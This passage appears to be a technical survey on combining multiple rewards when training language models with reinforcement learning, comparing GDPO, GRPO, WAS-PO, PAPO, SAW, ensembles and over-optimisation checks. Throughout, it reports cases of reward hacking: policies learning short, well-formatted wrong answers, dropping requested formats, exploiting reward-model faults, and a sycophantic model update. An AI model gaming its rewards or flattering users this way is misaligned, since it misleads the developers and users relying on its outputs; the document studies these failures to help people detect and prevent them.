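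This isn't obviously a fault, since a designer who adds two scores has chosen to treat equal totals as equally good. GDPO separates the two captions only because the two rewards have different spreads within the group, which has nothing to do with the captions' quality. For example, if the other two captions in the group score (0.20, 0.85) and (0.82, 0.18), the advantages are 0.28 and 0.22. The better arguments for GDPO are that it gives larger updates for winning on several rewards and that it stops the reward with the widest spread from dominating.

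### GDPO on tool calling and mathematics

Liu and colleagues first tested GDPO on tool calling, where a model writes calls to software functions. One reward, from −3 to 3, measured whether the calls were correct, and another, 0 or 1, checked the output format. They averaged the results over five runs.

| Model and method | Accuracy (%) | Correct format (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B before training | 17.9 | 4.7 |
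| with GRPO | 30.2 | 76.3 |
| with GDPO | 32.8 | 80.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B before training | 31.9 | 58.4 |
| with GRPO | 39.2 | 81.6 |
| with GDPO | 40.9 | 82.2 |

They also tried a simpler fix on the smaller model, subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. Totals of 0 and 2 then give advantages of −1 and 1, twice those for totals of 0 and 1. Accuracy was 29.3%, slightly below ordinary GRPO, and the model never produced the correct format. A plausible reason is that the format reward is small next to the correctness reward. When all the responses to a prompt tie on correctness, dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages from a difference in format as large as usual, and without the division they stay small.

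The mathematics experiments used one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, with the share of answers over the limit in brackets.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
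| Qwen3-4B | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

On a test of 30 problems, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO for all three models, but every trained model was less accurate than before training. With so few problems, one problem can change the score by up to 3.3 points. Across five mathematics tests and three models, GDPO was more accurate in ten of the fifteen comparisons, GRPO was more accurate in four, and they tied in one. GDPO had fewer over-length answers in all fifteen.

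On coding problems with two rewards, GDPO passed more test cases on all four benchmarks, by 1.1 to 3.3 points. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, the pass rates were nearly equal, but GDPO produced fewer errors and fewer over-length answers.

Other researchers have since compared GDPO with GRPO while testing their own methods. The tool-calling results in the table come from *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) and *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026). The mathematics and tool-use results come from *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (Yuan, Diao and colleagues, 2026), and the coding results come from *CorrGRPO*. All figures are accuracies or average scores out of 100.

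| Study and task | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, mathematics | 51.0 | 50.9 |
| Yuan and colleagues, tool use | 87.7 | 86.9 |
| He and colleagues, tool calling, 1.5B model | 32.6 | 33.8 |
| He and colleagues, tool calling, 3B model | 36.3 | 35.6 |
| Olaleye and colleagues, two rewards | 47.9 | 47.4 |
| Olaleye and colleagues, three rewards | 39.7 | 44.6 |
| Olaleye and colleagues, four rewards | 51.9 | 51.6 |
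| *CorrGRPO*, coding, 0.5B model | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| *CorrGRPO*, coding, 1.5B model | 35.6 | 35.4 |
| *CorrGRPO*, coding, 3B model | 43.3 | 43.4 |
| *CorrGRPO*, coding, 7B model | 47.3 | 48.9 |

GDPO is ahead in four rows and GRPO in six, mostly by small margins. The largest gap is for three rewards, where GRPO's results also varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of 7.6 points against 1.2 for GDPO. This fits the claim by Liu and colleagues that GDPO makes training more stable. GDPO is a reasonable default when rewards have very different spreads, but these results don't show that it generally improves accuracy.

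### Easy rewards and the limits of weights

In the mathematics experiments, the policies first learned to write short answers. With DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, the length reward came close to its maximum within about 100 of 500 training steps under both GRPO and GDPO, and correctness fell during that time. Correctness later recovered, more fully under GDPO. Under GRPO, it began to fall again after about 400 steps.

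Liu and colleagues conclude that weights don't reliably set priorities when one reward is much easier to earn than another. To prioritize correctness over length in training DeepSeek-R1-7B, they kept the correctness weight at 1 and lowered the length weight. Cutting the length weight from 1.0 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-length AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points, and not always upward. The share rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25.

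The published results suggest a simpler explanation for part of this. Training with GRPO at equal weights cut over-length AIME answers by 83.5 points and lowered accuracy by 5.2 points. If accuracy has a weight of 1, this trade raises the designer's weighted sum for any length weight above 5.2 / 83.5 = 0.06. A length weight of 0.5 therefore still favors the trade by a wide margin, even though it may look like a strong preference for correctness. The estimate is rough because AIME was used for testing, not training.

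GDPO's normalisation also gives rare failures large negative scores. Suppose 8 of 16 answers are correct and 15 are short enough. Each correct answer then has a normalised correctness score of 0.97, while the one long answer has a normalised length score of −3.75. If the long answer is correct, its combined advantage depends on the length weight as follows.

| Length weight | Advantage of the long, correct answer |
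|---|---|
| 1.0 | −2.78 |
| 0.75 | −1.84 |
| 0.5 | −0.91 |
| 0.25 | 0.03 |

At every weight from 0.5 upwards, training makes this correct answer less likely.

### Paying for brevity only when the answer is correct

A conditioned reward solves this problem. In the mathematics experiments, an answer gets the length reward only if it is both short enough and correct. If the length reward has weight w, a short correct answer scores 1 + w, a long correct answer scores 1, and any wrong answer scores 0. Every correct answer therefore scores higher than every wrong one, whatever the value of w. Under the plain sum, a short wrong answer scores w, so it ties with a long correct one when the weights are equal.

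The table compares the two length rewards on DeepSeek-R1-7B, whose AIME accuracy was 55.4% before training.

| Method and length reward | AIME accuracy | Over-length AIME answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, plain | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, conditioned | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, plain | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, conditioned | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only GDPO with the conditioned reward did better than the model before training. With GDPO, conditioning also raised accuracy on two of the other four tests, left one unchanged and lowered one by 0.4 points. With GRPO, conditioning lowered accuracy on three of those four tests and left one unchanged, so the conditioned reward alone doesn't explain the improvement.

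Weights worked better once one reward was conditioned on the other. As Liu and colleagues reduced the length weight from 1.0 to 0.25, the share of over-length answers rose steadily on both tests they report. A designer who wants a strict order between two values should probably build that order into the reward first and use weights only for finer adjustments.

Ye and colleagues give a caption its language-quality reward only if the ratio of its length to a reference caption's length falls within a set range. The range needs both an upper and a lower limit because a policy can raise recall by padding a caption and raise precision by leaving out anything uncertain. A steady penalty for differing from the reference length would push the policy towards that length early in training, before it had tried other ways of writing.

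### Correlated rewards

Making one reward conditional on another causes them to rise and fall together. Olaleye and colleagues trained a tool-calling model whose rewards for format, length and structure were all zero unless the accuracy reward was positive. The shared variation between rewards accounted for 34% of the variance of their weighted sum with two rewards, 49% with three and 57% with four.

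Whether correlation between rewards is a problem depends on what the weights mean. Two scorers that both detect rudeness count it twice, which the designer probably didn't intend. But if correct answers tend to be short, correctness and brevity are still separate goals, and a response that achieves both should get credit for both. A designer can't tell from correlation alone which situation applies.

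Bai and colleagues treat correlation as redundancy in their method, RDPO. For two equally weighted rewards with correlation ρ, they define the share of independent information that survives the sum as

1 / ( 1 + |ρ| )

A correlation of 0.5 or −0.5 gives a share of 0.67. To raise this share, RDPO whitens the rescaled scores, which removes the correlations between them. The researchers trained LongCat-Flash, a large language model, on four kinds of task and whitened only the rewards that occurred together in a task. They report that instruction following and writing improved, and that reasoning and coding were broadly competitive.

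Because RDPO weights its rewards equally, whitening could change how responses to a prompt rank only in the writing task, which had three rewards. In the other tasks, which had two each, whitening could change only how much each task influenced the policy. Any improvement on those tasks must come from the changed balance between tasks or from RDPO's other step, which compresses extreme scores.

### How whitening can reverse a reward

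With unequal weights, whitening can do more than the designer intended. WAS-PO, the method that Olaleye and colleagues propose, calculates

combined advantage = w · Σ^(−1/2) · A

where A is the list of normalised rewards, w is the list of weights, and Σ is the correlation matrix. For two rewards with weights a and b, where a is larger, this is the same as a weighted sum with the new weights

v₁ = (a + b) / ( 2√(1 + ρ) ) + (a − b) / ( 2√(1 − ρ) )

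v₂ = (a + b) / ( 2√(1 + ρ) ) − (a − b) / ( 2√(1 − ρ) )

As ρ approaches 1, the term with √(1 − ρ) grows without limit, and v₂ becomes negative once

ρ > 2ab / ( a² + b² )

The table shows the result for a correctness weight of 1.0 and a format weight of 0.3, which give a threshold of 0.55.

| Correlation | Effective weight on correctness | Effective weight on format |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
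| 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| 0.55 | 1.04 | 0.00 |
| 0.80 | 1.27 | −0.30 |
| 0.98 | 2.94 | −2.01 |

At a correlation of 0.98, a correct answer in the wrong format has a larger advantage than a correct answer in the right format. This happened when the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, where the correlation was about 0.98 at step 10. The average format reward fell from 0.67 at step 10 to 0.13 at step 500, while accuracy kept rising. The answer checker accepted the last number in a response even without the requested wording, so the policy could abandon the format without losing accuracy.

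The correlation fell quickly as the format disappeared, to about 0.41 by step 50. But WAS-PO estimated it with a slow running average of past batches, so the estimate stayed above the threshold and the weight stayed negative.

On tool calling, WAS-PO's gains in training reward, the usual training measure, did not carry over to new prompts. With three rewards, it achieved a higher training reward than GDPO in all seven runs, by 3.8% on average, but its accuracy on new prompts was 0.438 against GDPO's 0.446, a difference within the noise. With four rewards, its training reward was higher in all three runs, by 3.9%, but its accuracy was about 0.03 lower. With two rewards, even its training reward was lower than GDPO's.

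At the average correlation, the effective weight on length was also slightly negative in the three-reward runs. These runs didn't collapse, probably because acceptable answers differed little on the length reward. WAS-PO also normalises across the batch, whereas GDPO normalises within each group, and no experiment with three or four rewards separated the effects of the two changes.

Olaleye and colleagues don't recommend their own method for improving accuracy on new prompts. They advise designers to merge near-duplicate rewards or leave them unwhitened. Setting negative effective weights to zero would be another safeguard, but nobody has tested it in this setting.

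### Correlation in the denominator

*CorrGRPO* uses correlations without changing the effective weights. Ordinary GRPO divides the summed reward by its standard deviation, which is the square root of the sum of the rewards' variances and covariances. CorrGRPO divides by the square root of the sum of all entries in the rewards' correlation matrix. For two rewards that both vary within the group and have correlation ρ, the denominator is √(2 + 2ρ), which is 1.41 when the rewards are uncorrelated and approaches 2 as they become identical.

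Every response to a prompt has the same denominator, so the ranking and relative gaps are the same as under GRPO. Only each prompt's influence on the policy changes. CorrGRPO therefore can't correct for double counting within a prompt, and a reward with a wide spread still dominates the sum.

The method raised the average pass rate on four coding benchmarks by 0.8 to 4.2 points over GRPO, for models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. On the training benchmark's test problems, the 7B model solved 24.1%, compared with 15.8% when trained with GRPO, but fewer of its programs ran without errors (80.7% against 85.5%). The method also did better than GRPO on tool calling and, in most comparisons, on resisting malicious instructions while completing a user's task.

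These gains may have little to do with correlation. Suppose two uncorrelated rewards each have a standard deviation of 0.01 within a group. GRPO divides by 0.014, which scales the combined reward up to a standard deviation of 1, while CorrGRPO divides by 1.41 and leaves the update very small. Prompts whose responses get nearly equal rewards therefore have much less influence under CorrGRPO. The main experiments don't separate this effect from the effect of the correlations.

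### Protecting a primary reward

A designer may want one reward to take priority and the others only to refine the ranking it gives. But under a weighted sum, a large advantage on a secondary reward, whether positive or negative, can outweigh the advantage on the primary one. If a correct response has an advantage of 0.5 for correctness and −1 for length, and both weights are 1, the sum is −0.5 and training makes that response less likely.

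Yuan and colleagues call this advantage priority inversion. A conditioned reward prevents it in the mathematics example, but it also means that wrong answers get no feedback on length at all. Their method, PAPO, keeps some of that feedback. If the two advantages have the same sign, it adds them as usual, with a weight α on the secondary one. If they conflict, the combined advantage is

A_primary · ( 1 − tanh( α · |A_secondary| / |A_primary| ) )

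Tanh rises from 0 towards 1, so the secondary reward can shrink the primary advantage almost to zero but can't reverse its sign. In the example, with α = 1, the result is 0.5 · (1 − 0.96) = 0.02 instead of −0.5. The method then normalises the results again within the group, which can change a result's sign but never the order. A response above the group's average on the primary reward therefore always ranks above a response below that average.

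The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, with correctness as the primary reward.

| Method | Mathematics accuracy | Answers within 8,000 tokens | Tool-use accuracy | Tool calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.4% | 56.7% | 84.2% | 1.40 |
| GRPO | 51.0% | 81.2% | 87.7% | 0.33 |
| GDPO | 50.9% | 77.6% | 86.9% | 0.25 |
| PAPO | 59.9% | 87.6% | 89.9% | 0.33 |

The mathematics figures are unweighted averages over six tests, some very small. PAPO's largest gain over GRPO, from 46.7% to 70.0% on AIME 2024, is a difference of seven problems. On MATH, a much larger test, accuracy rose from 84.4% to 89.8%, which is better evidence of a real improvement. The researchers describe GDPO as a gating method, so their version may have conditioned the length reward too.

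They also adapted PAPO to PPO. Because PPO gives each token its own advantage, they apply the formula token by token, with a separate critic output for each reward. Average mathematics accuracy was 56.6%, compared with 43.6% for PPO on the summed rewards. In another experiment, on models that read images, they made safety the primary reward and helpfulness the secondary one. They report that safety improved and helpfulness was largely preserved.

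The guarantee is weaker for a value such as harmlessness than for correctness. The advantage is measured against the group's average, so if every response to a dangerous prompt is harmful, the least harmful one still has a positive advantage. Helpfulness can also reverse the order of two responses whose harmlessness is on the same side of the average. With α = 1, a response with advantages of 0.1 for harmlessness and 2.0 for helpfulness totals 2.1, so it ranks above one with 2.0 for harmlessness and 0 for helpfulness. A designer who wants a minimum level of harmlessness still needs a threshold on the harmlessness score itself.

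### Weights that follow the stage of training

Rewards also become less informative as the policy masters them. In one example from He and colleagues, a nearly mastered reward varies by only 0.05 between responses, which is noise. GDPO scales this noise up to an advantage of 1.41, almost as large as the 1.73 for a real improvement on another reward, and the wrong response ranks highest.

Their method, SAW, sets the weights at each step from the coefficient of variation (CV), which is a reward's standard deviation across the batch divided by its mean:

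weight of reward k = CV_k / ( CV_1 + … + CV_K )

For a reward that is 0 or 1, the coefficient of variation (CV) is √((1 − p) / p), where p is the share of responses that earn it. If 90% of responses are correct but only 10% have the right format, the CVs are 0.33 and 3, so weighting the rewards in proportion to their CVs gives format 90% of the weight. Designers can multiply these weights by fixed ones that reflect their priorities.

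In tests on tool calling with two small models, SAW improved accuracy by 0.1 to 1.0 points when added to GRPO and by 0.2 to 1.0 points when added to GDPO. These gains are small, and they are averages over four evaluations, which don't necessarily show how much results would differ between training runs. In these tests, correctness levelled off after about 25 to 30 steps and format improved later, even though format might seem easier to learn than correct tool calls. Designers should therefore measure how difficult each objective is instead of guessing.

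SAW works better for rewards with a natural zero than for reward models. Adding a constant to every score changes the mean, and therefore the CV, without changing which responses are preferred. For learned reward models without known bounds, He and colleagues suggest subtracting the lowest score in the batch from every score, but a single very bad response would then lower that reward's weight. SAW also gives a very large weight to a reward that almost no response earns, whether that reward is hard to earn or just unreliable.

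### Constraints with a multiplier for each reward

Constrained training adjusts the weights to meet a target. The designer states a minimum, for example that average harmlessness must be at least t, and maximises helpfulness subject to it. The policy trains on

helpfulness + λ · harmlessness

and after each step the algorithm updates the multiplier λ:

λ ← max( 0, λ + η · ( t − average harmlessness ) )

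where η is a small step size. While the policy falls short of the target, λ rises and harmlessness counts for more. When the policy exceeds the target, λ falls, possibly to zero. With several constraints, each reward has its own multiplier. *Safe RLHF*, a method from 2023, trained language models to be helpful under a safety constraint in this way.

In the four-response example, with the garbled response removed and a KL penalty of β = 0.5, setting the multiplier λ to 1 gives the ideal policy calculated earlier for equal weights. Its average standardised harmlessness is 0.13. If the designer requires an average of 0.5, λ settles at about 1.3.

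| Share of the policy's responses | λ = 1 | λ = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| A, helpful but harmful | 31% | 14% |
| B, balanced | 57% | 63% |
| C, a refusal | 4% | 12% |
| E, cautious | 8% | 11% |

The designer chose only the target, and the algorithm found the weight. But the target applies to the average, and the policy still gives the harmful answer 14% of the time. Extra refusals partly offset those answers, so the compensation happens across responses rather than within one. A condition that every response must meet needs a gate. The target must also be achievable, because otherwise λ keeps growing until helpfulness no longer affects the policy.

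Moskovitz and others used constraints for a different purpose in 2023. They looked for the level of each reward beyond which more reward no longer meant better text, and used those levels as constraints so that training would not push any reward far past them. They also found that the correlation between reward models affects where over-optimisation begins, as Olaleye and colleagues note. A limit measured for one reward alone may therefore be wrong when the policy trains on several.

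## Checking whether the combined score can be trusted

The designer needs a second measurement that played no part in training, because a rise in the combined score after training isn't evidence of better text. Lambert describes an early version of this check from Anthropic in 2022. The researchers split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against only one. At first both scores rose. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the reward model used to train the policy stopped carrying over to the other.

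A gap between the training score and an outside measure is the usual sign of over-optimisation. Lambert considers the problem unavoidable with learned reward models, but designers can still find out how far they can optimise a policy before the two measures diverge.

### The gold-model experiments

Collecting human ratings at every stage of training is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used most of these labels to train smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

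Two formulas fitted the gold score well. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score was

best-of-n: d · ( α − β · d )

reinforcement learning: d · ( α − β · log d )

where α sets how fast the score improves at first and β how fast the improvement wears off. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α / (2β) and disappears at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it still held when they tested it at 60,000.

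The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows slowly with n. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gold score would peak at a KL divergence of 4, or n of about 150, but would not lose its whole gain until n reached about 24 million. Under these coefficients, best-of-n is therefore unlikely to make text worse than the starting policy's, but reinforcement learning has nothing built in that similarly slows the growth of KL divergence.

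Part of the gap between the curves comes from selecting lucky errors. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves. Each extra point of proxy score then brings, on average,

variance of gold / ( variance of gold + variance of noise )

points of gold score. With equal variances, half of every apparent gain is real. But under this model the gold score never falls, so the fall that the researchers observed needs another cause, such as occasional very large errors or faults that the policy can seek out.

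Larger proxy reward models and more training data reduced over-optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at about the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's. Because reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n, a KL limit found with one method doesn't apply to the other.

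The main weakness of this design is that the gold model is also a reward model. If it overrates lists, a policy that writes more lists will appear to improve.

### Repeated rounds of reward-model training

An obvious remedy is to collect new comparisons on the policy's latest responses, retrain the reward model and continue. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of this with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 410-million-parameter policy. The gap between the proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, but improvements became small after the third, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

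The best results came from training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far and restarting the policy from its original state. The gold score fell below zero in the first round once the KL divergence passed about 200, but it stayed positive in the fourth. Continuing from the previous round's policy was risky because a strongly over-optimised policy rarely recovered, even with a better reward model.

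Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, because averages can hide errors among the highest-scoring responses. In every round, the distributions moved apart again at high KL divergence. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that retraining can also leave faults in place if the policy and the scorer develop the same blind spots. With a combined score, the designer would need new comparisons for every value, since the policy may have found a fault in any of the scorers.

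### A rising total with one faulty part

Suppose a policy starts with average standardised scores of 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.5 for harmlessness, giving a combined score of 0.75, the mean of the two. It then learns a formatting trick that raises the helpfulness score to 3.0 without making the text more helpful, and harmlessness stays the same. The combined score rises to 1.75, as it would if both scores had risen by one point. With ten equally weighted scorers, the same trick would raise the combined score by only 0.2, which could easily be mistaken for ordinary progress.

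Plotting the scores separately shows that only the helpfulness score changed. That score can change without the text becoming more or less helpful, so each value also needs its own check, independent of the reward models.

A total can also mislead when every scorer is accurate. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on mathematics with equally weighted rewards for accuracy, format and length, each between 0 and 1. Between steps 35 and 40, the total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length rewards together must therefore have risen from 1.19 to 1.88, out of a possible 2, as the policy learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers.

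The same thing happened in their test results. The table shows Qwen3-4B's scores out of 100, averaged over three mathematics benchmarks. AMRP is the researchers' own method, which gives more weight to rewards that are low, unstable or no longer improving.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length control | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
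| Weights based on recent reward changes | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 80.7 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

Fixed weights raised the average by 29 points but lowered accuracy by 18. AMRP was the most accurate but came third on the average. Anyone who mainly wants correct answers would choose the wrong model if they relied on the last column.

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, explain why training favours such shortcuts. In one setting of their model, a careful attempt is correct 91% of the time and short 10% of the time, while a quick guess is correct 10% of the time and always short. With one point for being correct and one for being short, the careful attempt averages 1.01 points and the guess 1.10. They prove that, in a simplified version of GRPO, the policy ends up always guessing, whichever behaviour it starts with. The proof covers any rule that treats the rewards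 alike and gives credit for satisfying only one of them, which excludes the product and the minimum because they give zero in that case.

Qwen3-4B solved 22.0% of problems within four attempts after training on a plain sum that included a brevity reward, and 58.1% when brevity counted only in correct answers. To decide which reward should take priority, the researchers propose training briefly on each one alone and choosing the one that moves the policy least, since a reward with an easy shortcut tends to cause a large change. This method picked correctness in every setting they tried, but those were all mathematics or programming tasks, and a sound helpfulness scorer might move a policy a long way for good reasons.

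The failure also occurs outside mathematics. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent trained on a weighted sum. The agent's grounding, cost and redundancy improved, but its share of exactly correct answers fell, even though its training score looked healthy throughout.

### Ensembles for a single value

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to merge the scores r₁ to r_K of an ensemble, whose members all judge the same value:

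mean = ( r₁ + … + r_K ) / K

worst case = min( r₁, …, r_K )

mean with variance penalty = mean − λ · variance of r₁ to r_K

The last two are cautious rules, which lower the score when the models disagree. The table applies all three to invented scores from five helpfulness models, with λ = 0.5.

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced answer | 1.8, 1.7, 1.9, 1.6, 2.0 | 1.80 | 1.6 | 1.79 |
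| Garbled text that fools three models | 3.5, 3.3, 3.6, −0.5, 0.1 | 2.00 | −0.5 | 0.36 |
| Garbled text that fools all five | 3.5, 3.4, 3.6, 3.3, 3.7 | 3.50 | 3.3 | 3.49 |

If three of the five reward models wrongly give the garbled text a high score, the mean still ranks it above the balanced answer, but both cautious rules reject it. None of the rules corrects the error if all five models make it.

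Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model and ensembles of five proxy reward models, trained on the same data with different random seeds. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, neither cautious rule for combining the scores led to over-optimisation, but taking the mean did when the labels were noisy. Ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

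In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a KL penalty, but a weight of 0.01 was enough. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to prevent over-optimisation, and a penalty that large clearly lowered the final gold score.

*Helping or Herding?* reached a less hopeful conclusion using human comparisons. For each task and model size, the researchers pretrained five models from scratch and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models with very similar accuracy on ordinary test pairs. But two reward models with different pretraining disagreed on the best of 16 responses more than half the time. Similar test accuracy is therefore weak evidence that two reward models will train similar policies.

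Ensembles whose members had different pretraining worked best. In best-of-n on summaries, the summaries they chose beat the starting policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for single models. Using the mean or one of the cautious rules made little difference.

Even the best ensembles shared faults. After the policy was trained for helpfulness, about half of its answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward was factual consistency, they became shorter and left out numbers, because a vague summary has fewer facts to get wrong.

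A standard formula shows why averaging can't remove such faults. If each of K models has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

ρ · σ² + ( 1 − ρ ) · σ² / K

Averaging five reward models removes 80% of the error variance if their errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, it removes 32%, and no number of models could remove more than 40%. The cautious rules depend on disagreement between models, which is least useful on the text a trained policy ends up producing. Reward models tend to disagree about borderline cases, but on text far from their training data they may all make the same mistake and disagree little.

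The two studies agree that ensembles help but differ on whether any over-optimisation remains, perhaps because Coste and colleagues measured success with the same gold model that had labelled the training data. If the ensemble and the gold model both overrated some feature of the text, more of that feature would have counted as an improvement.

Running five separate scorers takes five times the computation of running one. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs that need less, such as one shared network with several output heads or several small trainable add-ons. It reports earlier work in which the add-ons resisted over-optimisation better than the heads. Sharing a network probably also makes the scorers' errors more alike, so these designs are best suited to reducing random error.

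### A test procedure

These six checks are in order, because the later ones help to explain failures in the earlier ones.

1. Judge the outputs with scorers that played no part in training, at least one for each value and one for overall quality. They should have different training data and a different underlying model from the training scorers. In *Helping or Herding?*, a large evaluator trained on the same comparisons as the reward models revealed less over-optimisation than a separate language model did. The designer can run this check with best-of-n before any training, by comparing the outside scores at n = 1, 4, 16 and 64. If the outside scores stop rising while the combined score continues, reinforcement learning will probably exploit the same fault.

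2. Compare the scores with human ratings, both on each value and overall. If the scorers match people on each value but the combined score doesn't match their overall choices, the likely fault is in the scaling or the aggregation rule. The sample should include high-scoring responses from the trained policy, since those are the ones that training selects for. Coste and colleagues put typical agreement between annotators at 60% to 75%, so a scorer can't be expected to reach 100%. With 200 pairs, an agreement rate of 70% has a margin of error of about 6 points.

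3. Plot each score, the perplexity and the KL divergence throughout training, together with the outside scores. The collapse in mathematical accuracy described above took five steps, so a plot with one point every hundred steps would show the damage but not how it began. Perplexity can't replace KL in these plots, because it can fall while the policy drifts further away. A gain in training reward also needs confirming on new prompts, where the gains from whitening disappeared.

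4. Vary the weights, the scaling and the aggregation rule, and count how often the result changes. For ranking, the useful figure is the share of prompts that get a different winner. For comparing models, it is the number of pairs that swap places. In the table of mathematics results, AMRP comes first only if accuracy has more than 73% of the weight, with the rest split equally. A reader who sees only the equal-weight average would not know this.

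5. Read the highest-scoring texts, on the combined score and on each scorer separately. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026), which concerns image generation, defines reward hacking as a reward above its feasible limit combined with quality below an acceptable minimum. The text equivalent is to flag any response that scores higher than the best human-written answers, then read it. A model's internal representations may help too. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) found that they differed clearly between over-optimised and normal responses, in groups of eight of each. Those groups were already labelled, so the method may be less reliable at finding an unknown fault.

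6. Count known shortcuts before and after training: lists, length, copied passages, refusals, and stock advice to see a professional. Agreement with the user belongs on the list as well. Lambert describes a GPT-4o update from April 2025 that led the model to praise a user who claimed to be both a god and a prophet. A large increase is a reason to investigate, but not proof of a fault, because some questions call for a list or a referral. The designer can check by rewriting some responses without the feature and asking people whether they got worse.

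No fixed threshold separates a pass from a failure. A small fall in an outside score may be noise, so the designer should repeat training with several random seeds where possible. If the fall is consistent, the simplest response is to go back to the last version of the policy saved before the fall began.

### What to publish with the combined score

Readers need the average of each separate score and the share of responses that fall below a minimum on each value. The table gives both for two policies from the four-response example. The first trains on the equally weighted sum, and the second uses the higher harmlessness multiplier of 1.3. The combined score is the plain average of the two standardised scores.

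| | Equal weights | Multiplier of 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Combined score | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Helpfulness | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| Harmlessness | 0.13 | 0.51 |
| Responses with harmlessness below −0.5 | 31% | 14% |
| Responses with helpfulness below −1 | 4% | 12% |

The combined scores are nearly equal, but the first policy gives harmful answers more than twice as often and the second refuses three times as often. The designer should choose the minimum levels before seeing the results, and should publish the weights, the reference sample and the scorer versions.

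When a designer has trained several policies, the Pareto front (the set of Pareto-optimal policies) shows the available trade-offs. Plotting the front with one axis for each value lets readers choose according to their own priorities. The points should come from scorers that were not used in training, because a front drawn with the training scorers could simply show which policy exploited them most.

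Hypervolume summarises the front in one number. With two values, it is the area covered by rectangles that stretch from a fixed reference point to each policy. For policies with scores (a₁, b₁) and (a₂, b₂) and a reference point of (0, 0), Mukherjee and colleagues calculate it as

a₁ · b₁ + a₂ · b₂ − min( a₁, a₂ ) · min( b₁, b₂ )

The last term subtracts the overlap, which the first two terms count twice. Several policies are trained together to make this area large, which rewards both high scores and variety.

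Suppose one policy scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.4 for harmlessness, and another scores 0.5 and 0.9. Their rectangles, measured from (0, 0), have areas of 0.32 and 0.45 and overlap by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, so the hypervolume is 0.57. Adding a third policy that scores 0.7 on both values raises it to 0.63. Adding a policy that scores lower than another on both values would not change the hypervolume.

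The reference point can change which option has the larger hypervolume. A single policy that scores 0.75 on both values has a hypervolume of 0.5625, slightly less than the original pair's 0.57. If the reference point moves to the lowest acceptable scores, say 0.4 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, the single policy's hypervolume is 0.158 and the pair's is only 0.09. A paper that reports a hypervolume therefore needs to state the reference point, and readers still need the front to see which policy suits them.

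## What is lost when several values become one number

Some objections to a combined score are about reducing several numbers to one, and they apply even when every scorer is accurate and the policy hasn't exploited any of them.

### Different texts with the same score

With equal weights on the standardised scores, the balanced answer from the five-response example scores 0.65. A response with 2.3 for helpfulness and −1.0 for harmlessness also scores 0.65, and so does one with −0.7 and 2.0. A reader who sees only the combined score can't tell whether the text is balanced, harmful or close to a refusal, and a developer can't tell what to improve.

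The loss grows quickly with the number of values. If ten scorers each give a text a whole-number rating from 1 to 10, there are ten billion possible sets of ratings but only 91 possible totals.

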